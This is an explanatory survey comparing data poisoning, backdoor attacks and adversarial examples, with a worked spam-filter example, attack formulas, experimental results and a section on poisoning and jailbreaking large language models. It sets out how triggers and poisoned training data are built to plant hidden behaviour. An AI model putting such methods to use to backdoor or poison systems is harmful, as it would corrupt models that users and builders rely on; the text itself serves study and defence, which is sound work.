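# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks compared with adversarial examples: threat models and the realism of experiments

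## How attacks on inputs and attacks on training data work

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker can interfere while a model is being trained or while it is in use. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. In use, the parameters stay fixed and the model processes new inputs. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered at test time to make a trained model err; the security literature also calls this an evasion attack. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, word or situation, called the *trigger*.

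How dangerous an attack is depends on who could carry it out, so researchers begin with a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An integrity violation lets something malicious through while the system otherwise works normally. An availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts information about the system or the people who use it. The survey also sorts goals by whether the attacker targets one particular input or any input, and whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A spammer who wants a certain advertisement delivered has an integrity goal, with a fixed input and a fixed wrong answer ("legitimate"). A rival firm that wants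 customers to abandon the spam filter has an availability goal, which almost any error would serve.

### A small spam filter

The spam filter can serve as a running example. All its numbers are invented.

The filter learns from 1,000 messages, half of them spam. For each word, it counts the spam messages and the legitimate messages that contain the word, and adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The word's weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the spam count to the legitimate count. "Winner" occurs in 39 spam messages and 9 legitimate ones, which gives a ratio of 40 to 10 and a weight of 2. "Free" occurs in 79 and 39, so its weight is 1. "Meeting" occurs in 9 and 39, so its weight is −2. Every other word has a weight of 0. The filter blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. "Winner! Free prize inside" scores 3, so the filter blocks it.

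### Altering the input

The standard way to write the adversarial-example problem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters, which the attacker cannot change. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the input. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The set *S* contains the perturbations that the threat model allows, which are those whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. For images, Mądry and colleagues let no pixel value change by more than ε, as a rough stand-in for the picture looking the same to a person.

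For text, a natural measure of a change's size is the number of words changed. Biggio, Corona and colleagues use spam as an example in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017). The spammer can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Suppose the limit is one word. The spammer's best move is to misspell "winner" as "w1nner", an unknown word with weight zero. The score drops from 3 to 1, and the filter still blocks the message. With a limit of two, the spammer can also add "meeting", which lowers the score to −1 and lets the message through.

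In this filter the attacker can find the best changes by looking at the weights, starting with the largest. Biggio and Roli describe the evasion attacks on linear spam filters of the mid-2000s similarly. A neural network has no such list of weights, but an attacker who knows its parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, moves back to the edge of *S* if the step went outside it, and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent. Finding the highest loss could be intractable in principle, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. A much higher isolated peak could still exist,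 but the experiments gave little reason to think that gradient methods would find one. An attacker or a tester can therefore get a usable estimate of the worst case in reasonable time.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used another version of the formula. They looked for the *smallest* perturbation that makes a network output a chosen wrong label. Biggio and Roli think this is the wrong quantity for a security test. An attacker who can change three words has no reason to stop at two. By misspelling "free" as well, the spammer reaches a score of −2 and still gets through if the filter's threshold is tightened slightly. Biggio and Roli recommend letting the attacker use the whole allowance and plotting accuracy as the allowance grows.

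### Altering the training data

In a poisoning attack the attacker's choice reaches the model only through the victim's own training. The problem therefore has two levels:

$$\max_{P \in \Delta} \; A(\theta^{*}(P)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P,\, \theta)$$

The right-hand side of the formula describes training. The victim has clean training data *D*, to which the attacker adds poisoned examples *P*, chosen from a set Δ that limits how many there are and what they may look like. Unaware of the poisoning, the victim finds the parameters θ\* that minimise the training loss ℒ on *D* and *P* together. On the left, *A* measures how well the resulting model meets the attacker's goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses a formula of this type as a common framework for attacks that otherwise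 look quite different.

Suppose the spammer now wants "Winner! Free prize inside" delivered exactly as written. The spammer gets 40 messages containing both "winner" and "free" into the training set with the label "legitimate", and the filter's owner retrains. The ratio for "winner" becomes 40 to 50, a weight of about −0.32, and the ratio for "free" becomes 80 to 80, a weight of zero. The unchanged message now scores −0.32 and passes. With 30 planted messages, it would have scored 0.19 and the filter would have blocked it. A spammer who does not know the original word counts cannot tell in advance whether the planted messages will be enough.

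### Why poisoning is the harder problem to optimise

An attacker can test a candidate input by running the finished model once, but testing a candidate set of poisoned examples requires training a model. Gradient methods need many such tests, and Biggio and Roli give this repeated retraining as the reason gradient-based poisoning takes much more computation than gradient-based evasion. The gradient is also harder to obtain for poisoning, because the attacker has to know how a small change to a poisoned example would change the trained model.

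For some simple models, an attacker can calculate exactly how a small change to a training point would change the trained model. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They copied a training point, flipped its label, and used the mathematical conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy to work out how the classifier would respond to a small shift of that point. Then they moved the point a short step, solved the classifier again, and repeated until the error stopped rising. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single planted point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they display. However, the training set was tiny, and they assumed that the attacker knew all of it, which they call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst-case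 analysis.

Biggio and Roli say the same calculation is impractical for deep networks because it requires a lot of computation and is numerically unstable. One alternative is to run the learning procedure backwards and trace how each poisoned example influenced the result. Biggio and Roli's illustration of this technique used only 200 clean training images and a simple linear classifier.

An attacker can also avoid the two-level problem by using a *feature collision*. The attacker assumes that the victim will take an existing network, freeze the part that turns an image into a list of features, and retrain only the last layer. The attacker then alters a training image slightly until its features nearly match those of the target image. If the retrained layer assigns the altered image to its labelled class, it tends to assign the target to that class too. The attacker searches over small changes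 to an input while the network stays fixed, much as in the search for an adversarial example. But the attack depends on the victim not retraining the frozen part, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* reports that it becomes impractical when the attacker does not know that part exactly.

Poisoning can still be easy to carry out. The spammer with 40 messages did not solve an optimisation problem, and many backdoor attacks just stamp a fixed pattern on some training images and change their labels. Optimisation matters when the attacker wants few poisons or inconspicuous ones. It also matters to the tester, because when a crude poisoning attack fails, a better choice of poisons might have succeeded, and finding out takes a lot of computation.

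The contrast is also sharpest for images. Gradients are a poorer guide for text because it consists of separate words and symbols. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that people writing attacks by hand still find worst-case inputs for large language models better than automated methods do. Evasion therefore has less of an advantage against these models, though an attacker can still try a prompt and look at the answer.

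### Three kinds of poisoning

Poisoning attacks differ mainly in what the score *A* rewards.

In *general degradation*, the attacker wants the model to make errors on ordinary inputs. In the example, a saboteur could send 70 spam messages containing the word "meeting". The owner correctly labels them as spam, so the ratio for "meeting" becomes 80 to 40 and its weight rises from −2 to 1. The filter now blocks a colleague's note about Tuesday's meeting. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a real filter, SpamBayes, useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. They also showed a narrower attack that stopped a victim from receiving specific emails. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists general degradation attacks on deep networks, but those that keep the labels correct require control of a high proportion of the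 training data, and the survey leaves open whether they work in practical settings.

In *triggerless targeted poisoning*, the attacker's score rewards an error on a chosen, unmodified input, as in the spammer's attack with 40 messages. That attack lowered the weight of "winner" for everybody, so other people's spam now also gets through and the owner may notice. A careful attacker therefore adds a second term to the score that rewards correct answers on all other inputs.

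A *backdoor* causes errors on inputs that contain a trigger. The spammer invents a word, "quillfern", to use as the trigger and plants 15 harmless messages that contain it, labelled as legitimate. This gives the word a ratio of 1 to 16 and a weight of −4. "Winner! Free prize inside, quillfern" then scores −1 and passes the filter, while the same message without "quillfern" still scores 3. Since nobody else writes "quillfern", the filter's accuracy on normal mail does not change, so testing it on normal mail would not detect the backdoor.

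| Attack on the invented filter | Planted messages | Poisoning rate | Change to the message in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | none | 0% | two words | one message passes |
| General degradation | 70 | 6.5% | none | the filter blocks notes about meetings |
| Triggerless targeted poisoning | 40 | 3.8% | none | the chosen message passes, and so does some other spam |
| Backdoor | 15 | 1.5% | one added word | spam passes when it contains the trigger |

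The *poisoning rate* is the share of training data that is poisoned. The rates in the table follow from the invented word counts, so they don't show how hard these attacks are in practice compared with each other. The column for changes in use does reflect a general difference. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both training data and test data. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) write in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that researchers usually aim triggerless attacks at one image, and backdoors at any image that carries the trigger. They do not consider this difference essential, since a triggerless attack could also target a group of images.

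### Labels, access and success

Poisoning is *clean-label* if the altered examples still appear correctly labelled to a person, and *dirty-label* if the labels are visibly wrong. The difference matters where people check the labels, or where the victim assigns them and the attacker supplies only the content. The 15 "quillfern" messages are clean-label because they are harmless. The 40 messages with "winner" and "free" could be either. They are dirty-label if the spammer copies real prize scams and gets them filed as legitimate, since anyone who reads them will see the mistake. They are clean-label if the spammer writes true announcements ("the winner of the school raffle gets free tickets"). The effect on this simple filter is the same in both cases. With images, the attacker usually keeps the label and makes changes too small for a person to notice.

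*White-box* attackers know the victim model's internals, and *black-box* attackers do not. A black-box attacker may still be able to send the model inputs and see its answers, or can train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the real one. For adversarial examples, white-box access means having the trained model's parameters. A poisoner acts before those parameters exist, so white-box access has to mean knowing the training data, the type of model and the training procedure in advance, which is a lot to assume. Biggio and Roli add that even the least informed attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a spam filter, for example, knows what the filter is for and roughly what kind of data it learned from.

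The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. Say the spammer adds "quillfern" to 200 different spam messages and 170 get through, a success rate of 85%. The other 30 fail because the spammer mistyped the trigger, and the filter gives an unknown word no weight. If 20 of the 200 would have passed without the trigger, the backdoor accounts for only 150 of the deliveries. A success rate therefore needs a comparison, either with the same inputs without the trigger or with the same inputs on a clean model.

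### Early history, and training in stages

Both lines of research grew out of computer security, and spam was one of the first cases. In 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could defeat linear spam filters. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, classified attacks on learning systems, both during training and in use. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to the same year; they targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. The attack on support vector machines followed in 2012.

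In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli, who belonged to one of them, recall that their group wanted to know whether an attacker could evade malware detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned. Szegedy's group found that almost invisible changes to a picture were enough to change a network's answer, though they had expected to need visible ones. Many of these pictures also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, which is why attacks that use a substitute model can work.

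Backdoors first appeared in the literature in 2017. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The firm picks some training images at random, adds a trigger to them, changes their labels, and delivers a model that performs well on the customer's tests. That same year, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the training data alone. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* classifies their attack as needing no knowledge of the victim's model or the rest of its training data.

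These early studies mostly dealt with a model trained once, on one dataset, but a large language model is trained in several stages. In *pretraining* it learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant or agent, using smaller and more carefully chosen data. The single minimisation on the right of the formula becomes a chain of training procedures, each starting from the result of the one before. Rando and colleagues point out that different stages may be open to different attacks, and that a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. They also see no good way, at present, to optimise poisons for such a model, or even to define an effective poison.

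## What each attacker must control, know and predict

A spammer can get a message delivered by rewriting it or by influencing what the filter learns. Which is easier depends on what the spammer can access and when. The table below compares three attackers, all outsiders with no control over how the victim trains the model.

| | Adversarial example | Triggerless targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
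| Moment of access | while the model is in use | before or during training | before or during training, and again in use |
| What the attacker changes | an input | training data | training data, then an input |
| Knowledge of the victim | anything from full parameters to answers only | a forecast of the model and its training, plus the exact target | a forecast of the model and its training |
| Feedback before committing | often immediate | usually none from the victim | usually none from the victim |
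| Unit of budget | size of the change, or number of queries | number or share of poisoned examples | number or share of poisoned examples, and how conspicuous the trigger is |
| Who bears the effect | whoever relies on that one output | whoever relies on the model's answer about the target | whoever relies on an answer to an input with the trigger |
| How long the effect lasts | for that input, until the model changes | until the owner retrains or repairs the model | until the owner retrains or repairs the model |
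| How the owner can undo it | reject or correct the input | find and remove the data, then retrain | find and remove the data, then retrain, or filter out the trigger |

An attacker's limit on poisoned examples is hard to convert into a limit on queries to the victim. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean et al., 2018) treats both as constraints of the same kind, but an attacker can query an open service almost freely and can make far fewer queries on a site that bans people after one bad upload. The number of examples an attacker can plant also depends on who the attacker is. Most backdoor studies poison at most 5% of the data because, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an outsider reaches only a small part of it and must avoid alerting the model's builder. A malicious builder could poison all of it. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*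 (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2018) ranks attackers on training by strength, from those who can only read the data, through those who can insert or modify examples, to those who can tamper with the learning algorithm.

An adversarial example does not change the model. The owner can block the altered input, but the weakness it exploited remains. Poisoning changes the model, so every copy has the fault. To remove the fault, the owner has to notice it and find the examples that caused it, or retrain from scratch on data known to be clean.

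### Trying again or committing once

An evasion attacker can often send an input, look at the answer, and send another. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, did this to a network that Mądry's group had trained to resist small changes to images of handwritten digits. They tried random lines across a digit, one at a time, until the network misread it. The median number of tries was six. They needed no access to the network's parameters, design or training data.

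A poisoner usually cannot test the attack on the victim's model, because that model has not been trained yet. The poisoner can train a substitute to test on, but Rando and colleagues note that a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

The order of moves also matters to the defender. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed population of inputs. The defender can sample this population and train a new model that handles it. An attacker who moves after the defender can design inputs that exploit the new model's weaknesses, so the defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

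Papernot and colleagues warn that an attacker can gradually alter a model that keeps learning while it is in use. In the invented spam filter example, 30 planted messages were too few and 40 were enough. If the owner retrains the filter every week, the spammer can plant 30 messages, send a test message, see that it fails, and plant ten more.

Someone who posts an altered picture today to mislead a model built years from now must choose the alteration before the model exists, even though they aren't poisoning its training data. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such pictures work against later models. Its adversarial examples, made against four image networks that were state of the art in 2015, misled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

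### One access or two

A classical backdoor attacker needs access to the system twice, before training and again when it is in use. *FoggySight* (2020) describes a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues with a physical trigger, a specific pair of glasses that made the model identify any wearer as a particular other person. The attacker therefore has to wear the glasses in front of the system.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) object in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that such backdoors have the same shortcoming as evasion, since both require a change to the input at test time. Backdoors still have an advantage over evasion, because the attacker can choose the input later and does not have to search for a new perturbation each time.

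A triggerless poisoner needs access only once but has to choose the target before training. The formula that Shafahi and colleagues use for a feature collision shows why:

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

Here *f* gives an image's features, *t* is the target image, and *b* is a base image from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The first term measures how far the poison's features are from the target's. The second measures how far the poison has moved from the base image, and β sets its weight. The attacker needs *t* to compute the poison *p*.

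How hard this is depends on the target. A malware author already has the target file, because it is the program the author wants the detector to let through. A face is harder to predict, because a camera at an entrance takes a new picture each time, in different light and from a different angle. The Poison Frogs experiments did not include this variation, since the target was the exact image used in the formula.

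### Why poisoning can look like the less practical attack

The argument that poisoning is impractical has four premises: poisoners need a way to alter the training data, have to guess how the victim will train the model, cannot tell whether the attack will work, and have to act before the victim does.

Anyone who can use a model can send it an input, but far fewer people can add to its training data. This is a serious obstacle to poisoning when a company assembles its data privately, but a smaller one when the data comes from the public. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails and can add to the filter's training data just by emailing people inside the organisation. For web data, the chance that planted content survives collection and filtering should be measured case by case.

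The need to guess how the victim will train severely limited early attacks. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) notes that previous work had shown clean-label targeted poisoning only with complete knowledge of the victim's model, and it presents poisons that transfer to models the attacker does not know. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) knows nothing about the victim's network or training procedure, but has the complete clean dataset on which the victim will train and can relabel part of it.

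Wrong guesses also make evasion attacks less successful, at least when attackers cannot query the victim and must use a substitute model. Suciu and colleagues tested a standard evasion attack on handwritten digits while withholding different kinds of knowledge from the attacker. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time. When the attacker's substitute network had one hidden layer fewer than the victim's, the attack fooled the substitute in 99% of attempts and the victim in 10%. When the attacker saw only images with the border cropped off, it fooled the substitute in 67% of attempts and the victim in 3%.

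Their own poisoning attack, StingRay, succeeded more than 60% of the time despite similar gaps in knowledge. StingRay ran on a different set of images, so the results are not directly comparable. It also fed a trained network further batches of data in which at least one example in eight was poisoned, a level of control that Shafahi and colleagues think may be unrealistic. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that the same two factors govern whether either kind of attack carries over to an unknown model: how vulnerable the victim model is to begin with, and how complex the attacker's substitute model is.

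The lack of feedback is a harder problem. A poisoner who can query the finished model will learn whether the attack worked, but too late to change the poisoned data. Failure may do the attacker little harm if nobody notices it, so an attacker who is willing to try many targets or wait for the next training run can tolerate the uncertainty. The uncertainty is too great for a plan that depends on one person passing one checkpoint on a certain day.

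The best evidence that the victim's last move matters comes from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. They studied Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads that slightly alters people's photos before they post them. A face-recognition model trained on the altered photos should fail to recognise the same person in unaltered ones. The "attacker" here is a person protecting their privacy, and the "victim" is a company collecting faces from the web.

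In tests with photos of 530 celebrities, a model whose trainer took no precautions misidentified users of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. After the trainer ran the tools on other people's photos and trained the model to match altered and unaltered pictures of the same face, users of the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the model it was designed against, but failed against MagFace, a newer model, even though its trainers had not prepared for it. The model that the new version targeted misidentified people only 6% of the time if they had protected half their photos with the old version and half with the new one.

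This is a strong result for faces, but three things favour the trainer here. The tools are public, so the trainer can produce as many altered photos as needed. Faces change slowly, so photos collected years ago are still useful when a better model arrives. The user also has to defeat every future model, because any one that works can identify them. A spammer, by contrast, only needs one filter to fail for a few weeks, because a better filter next year won't affect messages that have already been delivered.

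### Why it can look like the more practical attack

The opposite argument starts from attackers who cannot alter the input. Shafahi and colleagues describe a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk. According to the University of Maryland's web page on Poison Frogs, staff can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses, so an attacker cannot change their appearance at the desk. An attacker might also want airport security to flag somebody else, who knows nothing about the plan and will not cooperate. Poisoning does not require changing anybody's face. The argument also assumes that poisons can enter the training data without inside help, that a few are enough, that ordinary performance does not suffer, and that the attack keeps working once in place.

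The security desk rules out adversarial glasses, but not every attack at test time. In a similar checkpoint scenario, Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the camera. The cases with a third party are stronger, because a disguise doesn't help a retailer who wants a competitor's email to land in the spam folder, or a developer who wants a malware detector to block a rival's harmless app.

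Clean labels make inside help unnecessary. For example, an employee could submit a poisoned photo for a company's face-recognition system, correctly labelled with the employee's own name. Suciu and colleagues tested whether an outside labeller would accept their poisons, which is more demanding than testing whether the poisons look harmless. They modified benign Android apps, giving each ten features copied from a malicious app, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals still counted as benign, 10,536 (89%) also counted as benign. The result covers only the labelling step, because the researchers put the poisons into the training data themselves.

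Whether a few poisons are enough depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. Shafahi and colleagues took a network already trained on a large image collection and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones and repeated this for 1,099 different targets. The attack changed the predicted class of every target and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average. But the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit the poison almost regardless of the other examples. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible.

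A single poison failed when the researchers trained every layer of a smaller network. The poison was a picture of a frog, altered until its features matched those of an aeroplane. During training, the network's early layers changed so that the poison's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed much the same. To stop the two from separating, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poison and used many different base images. With fifty such poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack succeeded more often on targets that were already difficult for the network to classify, with a success rate of 70% for unusual aeroplanes and 53% for aeroplanes chosen at random.

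The attack also keeps working without further effort, but only until the owner retrains the model or the target changes. The security desk example shows why someone might want such an attack, but the experiments did not test whether it would work there. They used pictures of dogs and fish, and small pictures of animals and vehicles.

These arguments concern attackers in different positions, so they conflict less than they appear to. An attacker who controls the input and can see the model's outputs has little reason to use poisoning. If the attacker cannot change the input, poisoning may be the only option that involves the model, so how often it fails matters less.

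### Small changes and real attackers

Comparisons between the attacks often take the standard adversarial example, with its invisible change to a picture, as the realistic side. Gilmer and colleagues disagree. They sort attackers by the inputs they may use:

- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker receives an input and may alter it only in ways that nobody could detect.
- **Content-preserving change:** any alteration is allowed if the content survives. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with it.
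- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker can make anything that would pass as real.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker can make anything that carries the payload, such as an advertisement in spam or working code in malware.
- **Unconstrained input:** anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes. The usual example is a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and designers of such cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. The mathematical limit on the size of a change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one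 pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it counts as a large change.

One reply is that the small-change rule was meant as a toy problem, not a description of an attacker. Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to introduce it as a problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would generalise. Rando and colleagues call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that fails when an attacker can change each pixel only slightly will also fail when the attacker can make those changes and others. The rule also gives researchers a common scale for comparing methods. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that it suits many kinds of system and makes attacks easy to construct.

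The reply justifies the rule as a test, but Gilmer and colleagues note that many defences against small changes make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. That helps the simplest attacker, who submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The defences have not generalised well either. When the researchers allowed changes to any pixel in the background of a digit, the accuracy of the defence that had held up best under the standard rules fell to zero. Later studies also found 18 proposed defences weaker than their inventors had reported.

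The same criticism applies to much poisoning research, which often borrows the rule by limiting how far each training image may differ from its original. A real poisoner only has to produce data that the victim will accept, and may have no original image to resemble.

With language models, researchers mostly dropped the limit on test-time inputs. Image classification needs some limit, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog does not show that the classifier made a mistake. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden, does not have to resemble any original text. The developer wants the model to withhold that content whatever the prompt, so the attacker may use any prompt. Rando and colleagues describe attacks that use role play, very long prompts or gibberish, and threat models in which the attacker may retrain the model. Researchers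 could set artificial limits, such as a fixed number of added words, but they have largely chosen to study the unrestricted problem and so lost the common scale for comparing attacks.

A poisoner has to get data into training. If the same person also has to type the trigger, they could skip that step and type a jailbreak instead. Planting a backdoor is worthwhile only if it is more reliable than a jailbreak, or if somebody else supplies the trigger, for instance because it occurs in ordinary use.

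### Adversarial examples as training data

Some attacks use evasion techniques to make poison. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) wanted to plant a backdoor without mislabelling any pictures. Adding only a trigger to correctly labelled pictures of dogs may achieve little, because a network can recognise the dogs without it. They therefore used adversarial perturbations to make the pictures hard to classify, so that the network would come to rely on the trigger. When the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger, but no perturbation, to another picture.

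This is a backdoor attack by every row of the table. The attacker acts before training, needs access a second time to present the trigger, and cannot adjust the poison afterwards. The adversarial perturbation is only a step in making the poison. Clean-label backdoors, whose poisoned examples are correctly labelled, usually need a higher poisoning rate than those with false labels and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). But this varies with the method. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) poisoned only 0.05% of the training set and required knowledge of only some representative examples of the target class.

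Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used adversarial examples to degrade a model's overall accuracy, which avoided the two-level problem. They trained a network on clean data, froze it, and altered every training image to raise that network's loss, as an evasion attacker would. The images kept their original labels. New networks were then trained from scratch on the altered images, and the poisoner did not know their designs or training procedures.

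On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a standard network's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, worse than guessing. With random noise of the same size, accuracy was 90.52%. On the much larger ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues pushed each class towards a chosen wrong class, and accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45%.

Their explanation is that an adversarial perturbation contains real features of another class, which a network can learn although people cannot see them. If a picture of a hen is given ostrich features but keeps the label "hen", a network trained on it learns to associate those features with hens. To test this, the researchers replaced the original labels with the frozen network's wrong predictions. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures did almost as well on clean images as networks trained on clean data.

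The perturbation in this attack is the same as in evasion, but the attacker's position is different. Fowl and colleagues imagined a social media company that alters its users' photos before publishing them, so that nobody can train a useful model on copies. Such a company controls all the data it releases. When the researchers altered only part of a training set, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on only the unaltered part. An outsider who altered a small share of someone else's dataset this way would deprive the victim of those examples but do little further damage.

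## Why poisoning is studied on models that researchers train themselves

Anyone who has made an adversarial picture can send it to a commercial model and find out within seconds whether it works. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports such a test on five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For each of 1,000 pairs of pictures, the researchers altered one picture so that the model would mistake it for the other. They succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, although only the companies can see the models' parameters. As a control, the tester can send the unaltered picture in one more query.

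To show that poisoning changed a model's behaviour, researchers need at least two training runs, one with the planted data and one without. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. At the lowest dose of poison, their smallest model did so in 58.3% of comparisons, and their clean model of the same size did so in 55.3%. The effect of the poison should therefore be measured from 55.3%, not from an even split. Runs on identical data also differ, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so a careful experiment repeats each run several times.

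### What stops researchers from poisoning a real model

The companies that build leading models rarely disclose exactly what is in their training data. An outsider can't add poison to the real dataset and retrain, and can't check whether text placed on the web ended up in it. If the finished model behaves normally, the outsider learns very little, because the company's crawler may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, later training may have overwritten its effect, or there may have been too few copies.

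Secrecy also makes input attacks harder to study. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update closed models silently and add components that process their inputs and outputs. Outsiders often don't know which version they are testing and can't reproduce earlier results. Still, a successful adversarial example shows that the system failed at the time of the test.

Researchers mention the cost of training more often than any other obstacle. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) call it a key limit on research into poisoned pretraining data. Training the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, took 184,320 hours of processor time, which they estimate cost about $300,000. Training the largest, with 70 billion parameters, cost more than $2.5 million.

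Those figures are for a single training run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poison samples, and trained each three times, for a total of 72 models. These models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. If each had cost as much to train as the smallest Llama 2, the experiment would have cost more than $21 million. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), earlier poisoning research on large language models was confined to the post-training stages because of the expense of pre-training.

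Poisoning a company's model through text on a website is also slow. A crawler has to collect the text, and a company has to assemble a dataset, train a model on it, complete post-training and release the model. This can take many months, and the researcher controls none of the dates. If the first attempt fails, the researcher has to wait for another model. The delay is much shorter for a system that keeps learning from its users after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of release, after users had taught it to post racist comments.

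An experiment on a live dataset could also hurt people who never agreed to take part. A tester who sends a model an adversarial picture can discard the wrong answer, but poison in public data may reach everyone who collects that data, and the researcher cannot recall it. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that poisoning a system is very likely "damage" under the US computer-crime statute, and so on its face a violation. The analysis is six years old and covers only US law. Its example is a system that retrains on users' feedback, and the law may treat poison differently when it is on a web page that a crawler happens to collect.

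Researchers have accepted weaker experiments to avoid such harm. Wan, Wallace and colleagues used only openly available models and datasets in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), so that no real users or companies would be harmed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit Wikipedia in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), but they made no edits themselves and acknowledged that this limited their analysis. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents performed scientific analyses on poisoned datasets. The researchers kept the datasets off the public internet and delivered them through a software wrapper, which they consider the only ethical way to test poisoning under realistic conditions.

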